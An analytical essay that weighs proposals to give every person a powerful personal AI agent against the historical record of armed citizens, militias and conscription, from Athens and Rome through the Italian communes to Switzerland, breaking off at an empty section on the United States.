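# Armed Citizens, Militias and Private Armies as Precedents for Personal AI Agents

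## What is the comparison between armed citizens and personal AI agents?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks on behalf of one person, its principal, such as claiming a benefit or bargaining over a contract. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) describe AI agents as combining perception, memory, planning and tool use, and think they may soon perform almost any digital task that a human can. Only a few companies build the strongest AI systems, and many people in and around the industry worry about how those companies, or a government that took charge of them, could use that advantage. One response is to give every person an agent of comparable power, so that the agents would check one another, the companies and the state.

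Defenders of republics have made a similar argument about weapons since the Renaissance, saying that a people who own weapons and know how to use them are hard to tyrannise. Some advocates of widely distributed AI openly borrow that argument. Others argue along similar lines without mentioning guns, and at least one of them leaves the use of force entirely to the state.

### Who proposes it

The fullest version comes from Meta, the company that owns Facebook and WhatsApp. In July 2025 Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* promised to bring superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability, to everyone as a personal tool. It said that others in the industry, by contrast, wanted to direct AI centrally towards automating all valuable work while the public lived on a dole. At that stage, Meta claimed to protect mostly personal freedom, meaning people's freedom to choose and pursue their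 own aims.

A year later, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which chief executive Mark Zuckerberg signed in August 2026, presented the same idea as a theory of safety. Its argument rests on a thought experiment about lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, Zuckerberg argues, justice would be fairer than it is now, because today's litigants are so unequal in skill and money. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity, business, government tyranny and AI itself, where many agents with different goals would "check and compete with each other" so that no single system could dominate.

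In his essay, Zuckerberg wants the balance of power to favour individuals, but he also wants the defenders who keep bad actors in check to always have more power and resources than those they watch. The defenders would have more compute and in some cases more advanced models, and AI companies would give the government partly trained versions of new models before release. These aims are compatible only if the government uses its advantage against criminals and foreign attackers and never against the public. The essay proposes little to hold the government to this beyond a private mode for agents and prompt public access to new models.

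The Week's *Meta* collected press reactions, which split partly over motive. Dave Lee of Bloomberg wrote that Meta lacks an all-powerful closed model only because it failed to build a competitive one, while Adam Thierer in National Review welcomed the optimism. Lee may well be right, but Meta's motive doesn't affect whether its argument is sound, and people with no stake in Meta's products make versions of it too.

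Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by private deal if bargaining were easy enough. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, expects agents to make it easy. Each person would have a "tireless" advocate, and the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting a factory's extra emissions. Krier calls the result a digital union against concentrated wealth. Obadia (2026) makes a similar argument in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British public research funder, describing agents as "faithful representatives" that mobilise and negotiate for people.

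*Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay by a political economist, applies the idea to government by proposing an automated delegate for each citizen. The delegate would watch the citizen's elected representatives between elections, follow council and school board meetings, file public comments and suggest how to vote. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, traces proposals to predict a citizen's views by algorithm back to at least 2018, before today's language models.

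*All Watched Over*, a 2026 essay, is more concerned with who ends up in charge. "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence," it argues, and that includes governments, safety-minded companies and a well-behaved AI. Its model is the personal computer, which 1970s hobbyists championed against IBM's mainframes. The essay concedes that the current trend is towards bigger systems in ever larger data centres.

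Unlike these writers, the gun-rights newsletter Open Source Defense rests the case on guns, in *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*. People usually defend technological freedom through the First Amendment to the United States Constitution, which protects speech. The newsletter prefers the Second, which protects the right to keep and bear arms, because that amendment accepts that a technology is dangerous and still favours decentralizing it, on the expectation that the good effects will counter the bad ones. *The Right to Bear Technology* (Boyle, 2025) adds an investor's version: arms are the one technology that the Constitution's amendments name, and they exist to enforce the other rights. Its history fits an armed citizenry rather poorly, though, because it is about private firms arming a state: Lockheed made missiles, and the Defense Department bought 72 percent of all integrated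 circuits in 1965.

### The older claim, in terms and premises

*Distributed force* means that many people or groups hold the means of violence and can use them without a ruler's permission. Until it submitted to the Norwegian king in the 1260s, medieval Iceland had courts and an assembly but no king or police, so a farmer who won a lawsuit had to enforce the judgment himself with the help of kin and allies. *Consolidation* is the process by which such force comes under one ruler, government or small group. In 1588, for example, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had nearly finished subduing Japan's warring lords, ordered his officials to collect farmers' swords, spears and guns.

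A *militia* is a part-time force of ordinary residents who keep their own arms or receive them from the authorities. The Massachusetts men who fought at Lexington and Concord in April 1775 were militiamen. The British regulars they fought belonged to a *standing army*, a permanent, paid, full-time force under a government's command. A *retainer* owes service to a lord, often under arms, in return for pay, land or protection. The retainers of the Earl of Warwick in fifteenth-century England wore his badge, a ragged staff. Their weapons looked like distributed force to the king, but a tenant they threatened would have noticed only that the earl was strong.

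In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the body that successfully claims the *monopoly of legitimate violence* within a territory. This definition is the usual test for when consolidation is complete. The word "legitimate" is necessary because criminals own guns under every government. An armed bank guard does not break the monopoly, because the state licenses him to carry his weapon.

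People who claim today that arms restrain rulers often quote Alexander Hamilton's *Federalist* No. 29 (1788), as does an opinion piece in The Nicholls Worth, a student newspaper in Louisiana. Hamilton wrote that even a large army could not threaten liberty while a large body of citizens, nearly as well drilled and skilled with weapons as the soldiers, stood ready to defend their rights. The Rutherford Institute, an American civil-liberties group, makes a modern version of the claim, that the right to bear arms is a check on the authorities' political power and a warning to them. Hamilton's own position was narrower than either modern use of it, since in the same essay he dismissed drilling the whole militia as futile and harmful and asked instead for a smaller, well-trained select corps.

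Spelled out, the general claim needs at least these premises:

1. Many ordinary people, and not only the ruler's own men, hold weapons.
2. Their weapons and skill, taken together, come close enough to those of the ruler's forces that crushing them would cost the ruler dearly.
3. They decide for themselves when to fight. The ruler does not command them, and does not control anything they cannot fight without, such as gunpowder or pay.
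4. When the ruler oversteps, enough of them act together.
5. In the meantime they do not use their weapons to dominate one another, or people who have none.
6. A ruler who foresees resistance gives way, and does not instead disarm the population, buy off its leaders or raise a bigger army.

Conclusion: widely held arms keep a population free, and go on doing so.

The AI proposal then needs a seventh premise, that personal agents resemble weapons in the respects on which the first six depend.

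Even without historical evidence, premises 2 and 4 look shaky for agents. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) supposes that people hold 60 percent of the agency in the world, that companies and states hold 20 percent each (the numbers are illustrative), and that every person then gets a loyal AI representative. It would be strange if companies and states got none, given who pays for AI, and if they get them too, they can spend far more on computation. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but those lawyers are still human and can be outwitted. Kulveit expects a cheap personal model to lose to a corporate model running at full expense, though he says this is unclear and that a theory of how such gaps affect bargaining would be useful.

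Kulveit adds that equal models would not fix the problem, because a company's agents share information and one set of goals, while citizens' agents have as many sets of goals as there are citizens. Krier thinks easy bargaining would remove this difficulty, but the little evidence available does not support him. *Building Political Superintelligence* describes an experiment in which AI agents with different goals tried to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing of substance done. This was only one experiment, and the essay treats the failure as solvable by better design. Kulveit concludes that personal agents help at the margin and that people also need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens.

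Premise 5 is less disputed than one might expect. Krier concedes that bargaining can do little to stop someone who wants to release a pathogen, and assigns that job to the state, along with enforcing contracts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares concentrated with widely diffused AI and finds that "neither pattern is automatically safe"; the result depends on accountability and on who holds authority in practice.

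The comparison with arms matters most for premise 6. Krier acknowledges a problem that economists call the political Coase theorem. No higher authority can enforce a contract with the sovereign, so the sovereign can always break it. His remedies are public records of what agents negotiate and automated audits of officials, which make cheating more politically damaging. Believers in the militia had a blunter remedy, which was to arm citizens so that they could resist a sovereign that broke its word.

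### Five questions to ask of any armed society

Counting weapons is not enough to show whether any of these premises is true. A country can have many muskets, but they might belong to the king, or to farmers who can't get gunpowder.

The comparison starts with who owned the weapons. A militiaman might keep a musket at home or draw one from the town's store, which an official could lock. *Building Political Superintelligence* raises the same point about AI under the heading "We don't own our agents". The model company runs the infrastructure and can change an agent's behaviour at any time, so a user cannot be sure what the agent will do when asked to lodge a complaint against that company.

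Ownership did not always bring command, since a retainer could own his sword and have no say in when to draw it. The question of who commands also applies to personal agents. Krier's agent would obey the law first, then its provider's terms, and its user only within those limits. The Cooperative AI Foundation finds a common flaw in digital stand-ins for citizens: once the stand-in is built, the person has no further say in how it represents them.

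Agents, like armies, depend on their suppliers. Armies need food, gunpowder and pay, and whoever provides these can often stop a war without disarming anyone. An agent needs computing power the whole time it works. Meta would offer a free version to billions of people and auction additional compute, which keeps the price down but still lets Meta cut off the supply.

Those who celebrate armed peoples most often overlook the people who went without weapons. "The people" in arms usually meant free men, often only those with property or the right religion, and they sometimes turned their weapons on everyone else. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) anticipates a similar divide with AI. Richer people could use better agents to get more out of health and legal systems, or use swarms of agents to overwhelm a public consultation. Citizens with no agent would lose out if public services came to be designed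 as if everyone had one. Krier proposes public vouchers, or possibly a legal right to an agent.

The final point of comparison is how long the arrangement lasted and what ended it. Conquest can end it, but a ruler can also hire the armed men, tax them until they sell their property, or wait until they would rather pay someone else to serve. Zuckerberg describes one way his own proposal could end, in which a self-improving AI system uses a fraction of the world's computing power to become more powerful than everyone else's systems combined. His remedy is for Meta and like-minded firms to build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while committing most of it to individuals' goals.

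### Why the surviving cases mislead

Switzerland still has a militia army, and its history is easy to find. Advocates of an armed citizenry seldom mention the peasants of Dithmarschen, on the North Sea coast of Germany, who also had a self-governing republic. These peasants destroyed a Danish king's army at Hemmingstedt in 1500 but lost their independence to another invasion in 1559. The Stedinger, peasants near Bremen who refused to pay their archbishop, fared worse. A crusading army crushed them in 1234, and much of what historians know about them comes from churchmen.

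Cases that lasted are overrepresented in the historical record because they leave archives, anniversaries and descendants who tell the story, while those that failed early may leave only a line in a chronicle. In a hypothetical example, twenty armed communities defied their lords and two kept their freedom. If records survive for both successes but only three of the failures, even a careful historian will count two successes in five, or 40 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent. Advocates make the distortion worse when they pick a famous victory first and then trace it back to the weapons.

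The historical record is biased in more than one direction. Governments write far more than stateless societies do, and they write most about their armed subjects when those subjects cause trouble, so decades in which neighbours kept weapons and lived peacefully can go unrecorded. Successful deterrence is even harder to see. If a king drops a new tax because he fears his armed tenants, the only record may be an unchanged tax roll, which looks the same as that of a king who never considered the tax.

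## Do ordinary people gain political rights when rulers need or fear their weapons?

Scholars who try to measure whether arms bring political rights tend to look at who could vote and when, because laws that widen the vote are dated and written down, unlike concessions such as a quietly dropped tax. The theory they are testing is much older than mass voting.

### From cavalry to the atomic bomb

Aristotle's *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, matched forms of government to kinds of soldier. Only rich men could afford horses, so a city that depended on cavalry for its safety was likely to become a strong oligarchy. Heavy infantry went with a second form of oligarchy, because that service also suited the rich better than the poor. Light-armed troops and sailors were "wholly democratic", and when rich and poor fought each other in the city, the lightly armed poor often won. Aristotle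 warned that an oligarchy that recruits light troops from the lower classes "raises a power against itself". He advised oligarchs to train their own sons to fight that way and to give the people some share in government.

Elsewhere in the same work, Aristotle wrote that horsemen governed the Greek cities after they got rid of their kings, and that more men gained a share in power as the cities grew and heavy infantry became stronger. He thought infantry needed discipline as well as weapons, because it had been useless without it. He also noticed that rulers influenced who had weapons. Oligarchies fined rich men who owned no arms but excused the poor, which left the poor unarmed.

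Max Weber later called the basis of democratization "everywhere purely military", crediting the disciplined infantry of ancient and medieval cities. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski made the idea measurable with the *military participation ratio*, the share of a population used in war. For example, a hypothetical kingdom of one million people that fights with 5,000 knights has a ratio of 0.5 percent, while a city of 100,000 that fights with 10,000 infantrymen has a ratio of 10 percent. Other things being equal, Andreski would expect the city to be less stratified. Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), a blog essay on the book, quotes his explanation that military organization shapes society mainly by distributing "naked power", the ability to use violence.

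Stokes-Avery's *Sacrifice, Citizenship, and Democratic Power* sets out the conditions Andreski attached to this claim. A high participation ratio levels a society when soldiers equip themselves, as Greek and Roman citizens did, but tends to worsen inequality when the state pays for the army. Andreski also classified armies by subordination, roughly how strictly soldiers obey their superiors, and by cohesion, how firmly the force holds together. He thought democracy was most likely where participation was high and both subordination and cohesion were low, but he didn't expect the future to look like that. According to *Liberty and Power*, he thought that power concentrates where attack has the advantage over defence, that growing armies make societies more hierarchical, and that organized forces were becoming so much stronger than unarmed populations that holding down the whole world would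 become "fairly easy".

Nine years before Andreski's book, Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend towards despotism. When it is cheap and simple, he wrote, "the common people have a chance". He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. He thought the flintlock musket made the American and French revolutions possible because workshops almost anywhere could make one. By his count, only five states could wage war on a grand scale by 1939, and only three by 1945.

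Orwell qualified this rule by saying that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". He also did not think cheap weapons were always good. An atomic bomb as easy to make as a bicycle, he wrote, might have ended the centralised police state, or it might have plunged everyone back into barbarism.

Aristotle's sailors don't fit Orwell's rule. A trireme, a Greek warship, was far too expensive for a poor man to own, yet it gave poor men political influence because it needed about 170 of them to row it. Athens could not fight at sea without the rowers, even though they had no weapons of their own to threaten anyone with.

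### Rights for service, and rights out of fear

The rowers illustrate the *exchange mechanism*, in which rulers grant rights in return for military service. In the *revolt mechanism*, rulers grant rights because armed people could overthrow them. The two are hard to tell apart because a mass army can trigger either one, but *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) works out where their predictions differ.

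If rulers grant rights as a reward for service, the rights should go to the people who serve. The reward should be something rulers can give to one group and not another, such as the vote, and it should be largest in wartime, when service can be fatal. If rulers grant rights out of fear, they should give up more, for instance by holding elections where there were none or letting parliament choose the government. They should also do so just after a war, when soldiers have not yet demobilized and can rebel without leaving their country open to the enemy.

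Rulers grant rights in exchange for military service only when they have no cheaper source of force. A ruler with oil money has less need to bargain with citizens, and one who could send machines to fight would have even less. A ruler who fears the people may also decide not to arm them at all. Stokes-Avery, summarising the work of the sociologist Miguel Centeno, writes that Latin American elites worried about the power ordinary people would gain from military service and often hired foreign mercenaries instead.

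The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who wrote one of the best-known accounts of the revolt mechanism, argue that a frightened ruler would offer the vote rather than cheap bread because the threat of revolt is temporary. Once the crowd goes home, he can break his promise about bread, but taking back the vote is harder.

Military service does not always bring rights, either. Philip Klinkner and Rogers Smith, again in Stokes-Avery's summary, found that Black Americans made progress only when three things coincided: a large war that used Black soldiers, an enemy against whom America had to justify its founding values, and a protest movement at home. Yagil Levy calls a group's ability to turn military service into civilian rewards "convertibility", and he lists the participation ratio as only one of five variables that affect it.

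### The odds of a revolt

The revolt mechanism needs a ruler who believes that a revolt might succeed. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose the probability of success is

P = A / (A + G)

where A is the number of rebels times the effectiveness of each, and G is the number of soldiers times theirs. With 50,000 rebels at an effectiveness of 0.2, A is 10,000. With 10,000 soldiers at an effectiveness of 1, G is also 10,000, so the revolt has a 50 percent chance. If only 5,000 people join, A drops to 1,000 and the chance drops to about 9 percent. The chance is the same 9 percent if all 50,000 join but the soldiers become ten times as effective, and Jacob Hariri and Asger Wingender argue that modern weapons have in fact shifted the odds towards dictators.

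A is the effectiveness of people's weapons (premise 2 of the armed-citizen argument) multiplied by the number of people who act together (premise 4). Better weapons therefore help a large crowd more. Doubling the rebels' effectiveness to 0.4 adds about 17 percentage points to their chance of success if 50,000 join and about 8 points if 5,000 do. Yet no individual has much reason to go first, because one more rebel in a crowd of 50,000 improves that chance by only about five in a million and risks being killed. A ruler may therefore gain as much from arresting the organisers as from confiscating the guns.

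The ruler also has a threshold, and he grants the vote only when overthrow is likely enough. Suppose he would lose 100 if overthrown and 30 if he granted the vote. If the chance of overthrow is 50 percent, he expects to lose 50 by refusing, so he grants the vote. If it is 9 percent, he expects to lose only 9, so he refuses. With these numbers, the rebels gain nothing from any turnout below about 21,400.

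If 5,000 of the 10,000 soldiers join the rebels with their training and weapons, A rises to 15,000, G falls to 5,000 and the revolt's chance of success rises to 75 percent. This is a good reason to expect rulers to worry about conscription, which trains and arms large numbers of ordinary men. The formula is crude, and rulers have to guess the turnout. Their guesses may matter more than the true odds.

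### Conscription and the vote since 1817

Ingesson and colleagues tested both mechanisms on conscription, the compulsory enlistment of citizens for temporary service. They combined existing data on recruitment, voting, wars, regimes and coups from 1817 to the early 2000s. Their analysis of voting rights began with 9,480 country-years, each being one country in one year. They dropped every year in which all men could already vote. This excluded the United States, because on paper all its men could vote before the recruitment data begin. In the remaining 1,371 country-years, countries extended the vote to men of more social classes 47 times, first in Portugal in 1834 and last in Brazil in 1985.

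Conscription by itself made no detectable difference. Countries with conscription were much more likely to widen the male vote only when they were also at war. The study's main model controls for income, growth, urbanization, land inequality and dependence on oil and minerals, and gives these chances that a country extends the male vote in a given year:

| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
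| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

If those chances held steady, a country with conscription would have a 47 percent chance of widening the vote during a five-year war, compared with 11 percent during five years of peace.

The wartime effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. In the main model, the coefficient for conscription and war together, over and above their separate effects, is 2.00, with a standard error of 0.96. In terms of odds, war multiplies the effect of conscription by about seven, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from just over one to almost fifty. The controls also cut the sample to 837 country-years, only about 110 of which lacked conscription, so there are few wars without conscripts to compare with. Without controls, the coefficient is larger and much more precise, at 2.38 with a standard error of 0.53. The result also held when the researchers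 allowed for fixed differences between countries, and when they looked only at conscription introduced in the previous five years.

Votes for women offer a test of the exchange theory. No state in the data conscripted women on a large scale, so on this theory conscription should not have won women the vote, and the study finds no sign that it did. Some women did gain the vote when a law rewarded service directly, as Canada's Military Voters Act of 1917 did by enfranchising everyone serving in the forces, including nurses. In 1918, Britain dropped its property test for male voters and let many women over 30 vote. David Lloyd George, who was prime minister at the time, later credited conscription, saying that "Millions of men were forced to risk their lives for a policy" they had no part in making. Although he was praising his own government's law, his explanation is the one the exchange theory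 gives.

Men who received political rights in exchange for military service could still gain little power. The new German Empire, which required men to serve in the military, let men over 25 vote in 1871, just after the war with France. But the chancellor still answered to the emperor, not to the parliament those men elected.

The same study found less support for the revolt mechanism. Across 6,317 country-years that followed a year of authoritarian rule, conscription had no detectable effect on transitions to democracy (coefficient 0.08, standard error 0.22). Ingesson and colleagues also found no effect just after wars, when the fear of armed veterans should be greatest, but this is weak evidence against the theory. Only about 2 percent of the years in the sample follow the end of a war, and the standard error of 1.26 is too large to rule out an effect as big as the wartime one on voting.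 Adam Przeworski, who led the work on the voting data that the study uses, concluded from his own research that the threat of revolution was the main cause of suffrage extensions.

Conscription did not protect existing democracies, either. The American general George Marshall told Congress in 1945 that citizen-soldiers were the guarantee against a "group of schemers" who might misuse a standing army. The study finds no effect on coups, with a coefficient of -0.14 before controls and 0.26 after them, both smaller than their standard errors. Argentina had conscription and still lost elected governments to coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and conscripts helped carry out the Chilean coup of 1973. French conscripts did refuse to follow officers who rose against Charles de Gaulle, but Ingesson and colleagues regard that as an exception. Like the rebels in the illustration, conscripts have weapons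 but cannot easily organise a joint refusal, and the military expertise in a conscript army lies with its professional officers.

Stephan Pfaffenzeller's *Conscription and Democracy* (2010) had already concluded that conscription affects neither democracy nor its stability. He used the same data but mostly compared countries, while the Lund study also followed each country over time. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because neither finds an effect on democracy in general or on coups, and a comparison between countries would easily miss an effect that appears only in wartime.

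### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

Rulers can also pay soldiers in money, and the evidence for that exchange is stronger than for political rights. Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argued in *The Conscription of Wealth* that mobilization for mass warfare created demands to tax the rich more heavily. Their *Democracy, War, and Wealth* traced inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000 and found little evidence that extending the vote raised those taxes, but very strong evidence that mass mobilization did.

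Hemel's *Taxation as Compensation* reports figures from their later book, *Taxing the Rich*. Between 1913 and 1920 the top rate of income tax rose from 4 to 63 percent in countries that mobilized for the First World War, and from 10 to 17 percent in comparable countries that did not. Top rates did not rise significantly in the ten years after a country gave all men the vote. So the army's need for ordinary people did more to shift taxes onto the rich than their gaining the vote did.

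Scheve and Stasavage explain this by fairness. In the British Parliament, arguments that taxes should make up for some other unequal burden rose from under 6 percent of all claims about tax fairness before the war to 62 percent during it. People said that if the state conscripted men, it should conscript wealth too. Hemel, who reviewed the book, objects that the sacrifice of young soldiers would justify taxing everyone who stayed at home, not the rich in particular. He suggests that bargaining power explains the pattern at least as well, because armies needed huge numbers of soldiers and the rich could not supply them.

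The timing fits neither explanation well. Britain's top tax rate peaked in 1920 and 1921, after the First World War, and the American top rate stayed above 90 percent for more than a decade after the Korean War. Hemel concedes that his account can't explain why high rates lasted so long. Fear may have helped raise taxes at first, since veterans had just come home across Europe and the Russian Revolution was recent, but it hardly explains American taxes in the 1950s.

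### What is left of Andreski's claim

None of these studies tests Andreski's ratio directly. Ingesson and colleagues record only whether a country relied on conscription, so an army of 1 percent of the population counts the same as an army of 10 percent. Andreski also expected the most democracy where the state neither equipped soldiers nor demanded strict obedience, and it usually does both with conscripts. He could therefore have predicted that conscript armies would do little for democracy in general. He also maintained that conscription had "fostered egalitarian reforms", which the tax evidence supports.

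When rulers needed soldiers badly enough, large-scale military service sometimes won the vote for the men who served and led to heavier taxes on the rich. This claim is narrower than the usual one, but it withstands criticism. Those gains could outlast the need for soldiers. British conscripts of 1918 carried rifles that belonged to the army, and they kept the vote after returning them.

Evidence from conscription is poor support for the idea that owning weapons protects liberty, because conscripts' leverage came from their service. It also cannot show whether owning weapons protected the liberty of people who armed themselves and chose their own officers. Citizen militias are better evidence on that question.

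## Did citizen militias keep republics free, and how long did they last?

Athenian democracy lasted almost two centuries and the Roman Republic almost five. For most of that time, both relied on citizens who left their farms and trades to fight. Machiavelli and many later admirers gave these soldiers much of the credit for keeping their states free. How much credit they deserve depends largely on what they did when someone at home tried to take power.

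### Athens

Athens had no real citizen army before 508 BC. David Pritchard's *Democracy and War in Ancient Athens and Today* (2015) describes aristocratic leaders who raised a few hundred volunteers for short border campaigns and promised them land. In 508 ordinary Athenians rose against a would-be tyrant and expelled the foreign troops supporting him. Almost at once, the reforms of Cleisthenes gave the assembly and a new council the final say over laws and registered each citizen in his village or suburb. Commanders used the same registers to call up *hoplites*, heavy infantrymen who fought in close ranks. Athens sent 9,000 of them against the Persians at Marathon in 490.

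Hoplites bought their own equipment, and *Athenian Amateurs* (Webb, 2024) describes how poorer men joined them by acquiring a shield and spear. Still, only about 30 percent of citizens served as hoplites. Many others rowed city-owned warships for wages that came partly from the tribute of allied cities, which Athens kept in its alliance by force.

*Military commitments and political bargaining in ancient Greece* (Scheidel 2005) describes war and political reform advancing together in Athens for some 150 years. After Marathon, the Athenians began to ostracise leading men, or exile them by vote. After the fleet helped defeat Persia, they stripped an aristocratic council of most of its power and started to pay jurors. Scheidel thinks each reform made it easier to recruit for the next war, which led to further reform, though he accepts that the timing alone doesn't prove this.

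Other evidence weakens the link between a man's weapon and his rights. Okada (2017), in *Zeugitai and Hoplites*, points out that, apart from one fake constitution, none of the main ancient accounts of Athens' four property classes mentions military service. Historians have nonetheless often assumed that the third-highest class supplied the hoplites and the poorest class the rowers. Okada also notes that 700 men of the poorest class went to Sicily in 415 BC as armed marines. Rowing did not reliably earn men the vote either. Many rowers were foreigners or slaves, who made up more than half the rowers on some ships in one surviving crew list, and few of them ever became citizens. Citizens who rowed missed the assembly's votes while they were at sea.

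Scheidel also compared city-state cultures around the world. Of the 20 with usable evidence, 16 had probably mobilised ordinary people for war on a large scale at some point, and seven of those 16 were monarchies. So although Athenians probably did gain rights in exchange for service, mass service was also compatible with monarchy.

The best evidence that the armed forces protected Athenian democracy comes from 411 BC, when oligarchs seized the government while the fleet was at Samos. The crews rejected the new government, chose their own generals and went on winning battles against Sparta. The oligarchs could not hold the empire without the fleet, and Athens was a democracy again by 410. The rowers had possession of the ships, though they didn't own them, and were already together in one place under leaders they trusted.

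Citizen militias could do less against a better army. Pritchard (2026), in *The Cadetship of Classical Athens*, explains that Athenian hoplites managed without training for most of this period because nearly all their enemies were amateurs too. That changed in the fourth century, when Thebes formed a full-time infantry corps and Macedonia drilled its whole phalanx. At Chaeronea in 338, the Macedonians crushed an army that included 6,000 Athenian hoplites. A few years later, Athens voted about 50 talents a year, more than it spent on its cavalry, to train young hoplites full-time for two years and give each a shield and spear. About half of young citizens took part, but the reform came too late. Macedonia won another war in 322 and made Athens restrict full political rights to men with property.

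### Rome

Roman citizens with enough property had to serve when the consuls held a levy, and in the second century BC they normally bought their own weapons. The poorest citizens usually served in the fleet. The assembly that elected the consuls also grouped citizens by wealth and gave the votes of the rich far more weight.

Roman tradition held that the common people won their first protectors, the tribunes, by walking out of the city and refusing to fight. According to Scheidel, such political concessions were frequent in the fourth century BC but stopped after about 300. By then Rome had extended citizenship, and with it military service, to communities far from the city. Eventually up to three-quarters of citizens lived there and had little part in Roman politics. The aristocracy could recruit them without offering anything to the voters in Rome.

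The usual account of the Roman Republic's fall centres on Gaius Marius, consul in 107 BC. *Marius and the Soldiers*, an introductory history page, presents it as a view that some historians hold. In this account, Marius dropped the property requirement for military service and filled his legions with poor volunteers, who depended on their general for loot and land. Soldiers became loyal to generals instead of the state, and generals used them to take power.

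Specialists now reject most of this. Devereaux (2023), in *The Marian Reforms Weren't a Thing*, shows that Scipio Africanus had already taken volunteers in 205 BC, when the Senate refused to let him levy troops, and that Rome had drafted the very poor in several earlier emergencies. Marius himself went back to a normally levied army for his next war. Conscription continued under Augustus, who sold a wealthy Roman into slavery for cutting off his two sons' fingers to keep them out of the army. Faszcza (2021), in *Reformy Mariusza, czyli długie trwanie historiograficznego mitu*, notes that no ancient author mentions a set of "Marian reforms" and examines how nineteenth-century scholars presented them. Devereaux (2026), in a conference paper abstract posted as *Gap Week, March 27, 2026*, describes a gradual change that began well before Marius and was not complete until at least the reign of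 Tiberius, which began in AD 14.

This revision makes Rome a worse example for believers in the militia, because they can no longer say that the Republic fell because it replaced its citizen army with landless volunteers. When Sulla marched on Rome in 88 BC, the levy was still working, and most of his men were probably conscripts who owned some property. Roman militiamen could vote and had often paid for their own swords, but they expected their general to make them rich. Sulla's men followed him partly because they feared that a rival commander would take other soldiers to a profitable war in the east.

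Augustus solved the problem by making himself the paymaster. He set a standard length of service and paid discharge bonuses from a treasury with its own tax. Soldiers in the resulting professional army no longer had much reason to follow a rebel general, and they answered to an emperor.

### The Italian communes and Machiavelli

By the twelfth century many towns in northern and central Italy governed themselves as communes. Their citizens served in neighbourhood companies, the rich on horseback and the others on foot, generally with their own equipment. In 1176 the infantry of Milan and its allies helped defeat the emperor Frederick Barbarossa at Legnano. In 1250 the guildsmen and merchants of Florence organised twenty such companies and took power from the noble factions. Their regime lasted ten years, until Siena, helped by German cavalry, destroyed the Florentine army at Montaperti.

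In Scheidel's table, popular mobilisation in the Italian city-states is listed as "sometimes, mostly not". Wars grew longer, and fighting as heavy cavalry took years of practice. A month away from his business could cost a cloth merchant more than hiring a horseman. The cities therefore taxed their citizens and hired professional captains, the *condottieri*, on contract. Milan's citizens declared a republic in 1447 and hired one of the best captains, Francesco Sforza, to defend it. He turned against them, starved the city into surrender and became its duke in 1450.

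Mercenaries were only part of the reason communes lost their freedom, however. Many communes had accepted a lord well before they stopped using militias, often because armed factions had made ordinary life unbearable. Ferrara, for example, granted permanent lordship to the Este family in 1264.

Niccolò Machiavelli, an official of the Florentine republic, thought dependence on hired soldiers had ruined Italy. In 1506 he persuaded the government to create a militia, chose its officers and hired a mercenary captain to train it. The recruits were peasants from the countryside, because Florence's leaders were wary of arming people in the city. The government issued their weapons and gave them no political rights. The militia helped force the rebel city of Pisa to surrender in 1509.

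Three years later a Spanish army attacked Prato, a town near Florence that Machiavelli's militiamen were helping to defend. The militiamen broke ranks, and the Spanish sacked the town. The University of Edinburgh's *The Machiavellian Massacre* calls the sack a political disaster for the Florentine government, which fell within days. The Spanish restored the Medici family to power, and the Medici partly disbanded the militia and later revived it for their own use.

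Prato is a weak test of the armed-citizen argument because the men who ran had no share in the republic they were defending. Machiavelli continued to believe in militias. But *Machiavelli's Art of War*, a reconsideration of his 1521 book, points out that the character who presents his ideas in it is Fabrizio Colonna, a mercenary captain who had contributed greatly to Spanish success in Italy.

### Switzerland

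The Swiss cantons were small self-governing states that began to form a defensive league around 1300. They expected able-bodied men to serve with their own weapons, and these militias secured the cantons' independence by defeating princely armies. In some rural cantons, the men who fought also voted in open-air assemblies. In Appenzell Innerrhoden, a man can still show his sword at the assembly in place of a voting card. But closed groups of families ruled cities such as Bern, whose subjects in Vaud had to serve in its militia and had no say in its government. In 1798 the militias failed to stop France from overrunning the league.

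The Swiss cantons fought a short civil war in 1847 and adopted a federal constitution the next year. A new constitution in 1874 gave the federal government control of military training and equipment. It also promised every soldier his first weapons for free and let him keep them under conditions set by federal law.

Those conditions have become stricter. In July 2007, Deutsche Welle's *A Gun in Every Home* reported that soldiers still went home with an assault rifle and 50 rounds. Parliament soon ended home storage of army ammunition for nearly all soldiers. Only about 2,000 of 120,000, specialists such as airport guards, would continue to keep it at home, according to Swissinfo's *Soldiers can keep guns at home but not ammo*. Swissinfo's *Security of army guns to be improved* reports that soldiers can leave their rifles at an army centre for free and need a permit to keep one after their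 service. The army also disables automatic fire on the current rifle before handing it over, and Swissinfo's *Troops pay to keep latest assault rifle at home* reports that the new owner pays for the work.

Soldiers can still buy ammunition privately for target shooting, but the state controls the army's supply and decides when to call soldiers up. More independence probably would not have made the Swiss freer. In 1839 thousands of country people armed with guns and farm tools marched on Zurich and brought down its liberal government, which had angered them by appointing an unorthodox theologian to the university. Federal control did not make the militia safe for citizens either. In 1932 army recruits fired on a left-wing crowd in Geneva and killed 13 people.

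### The United States

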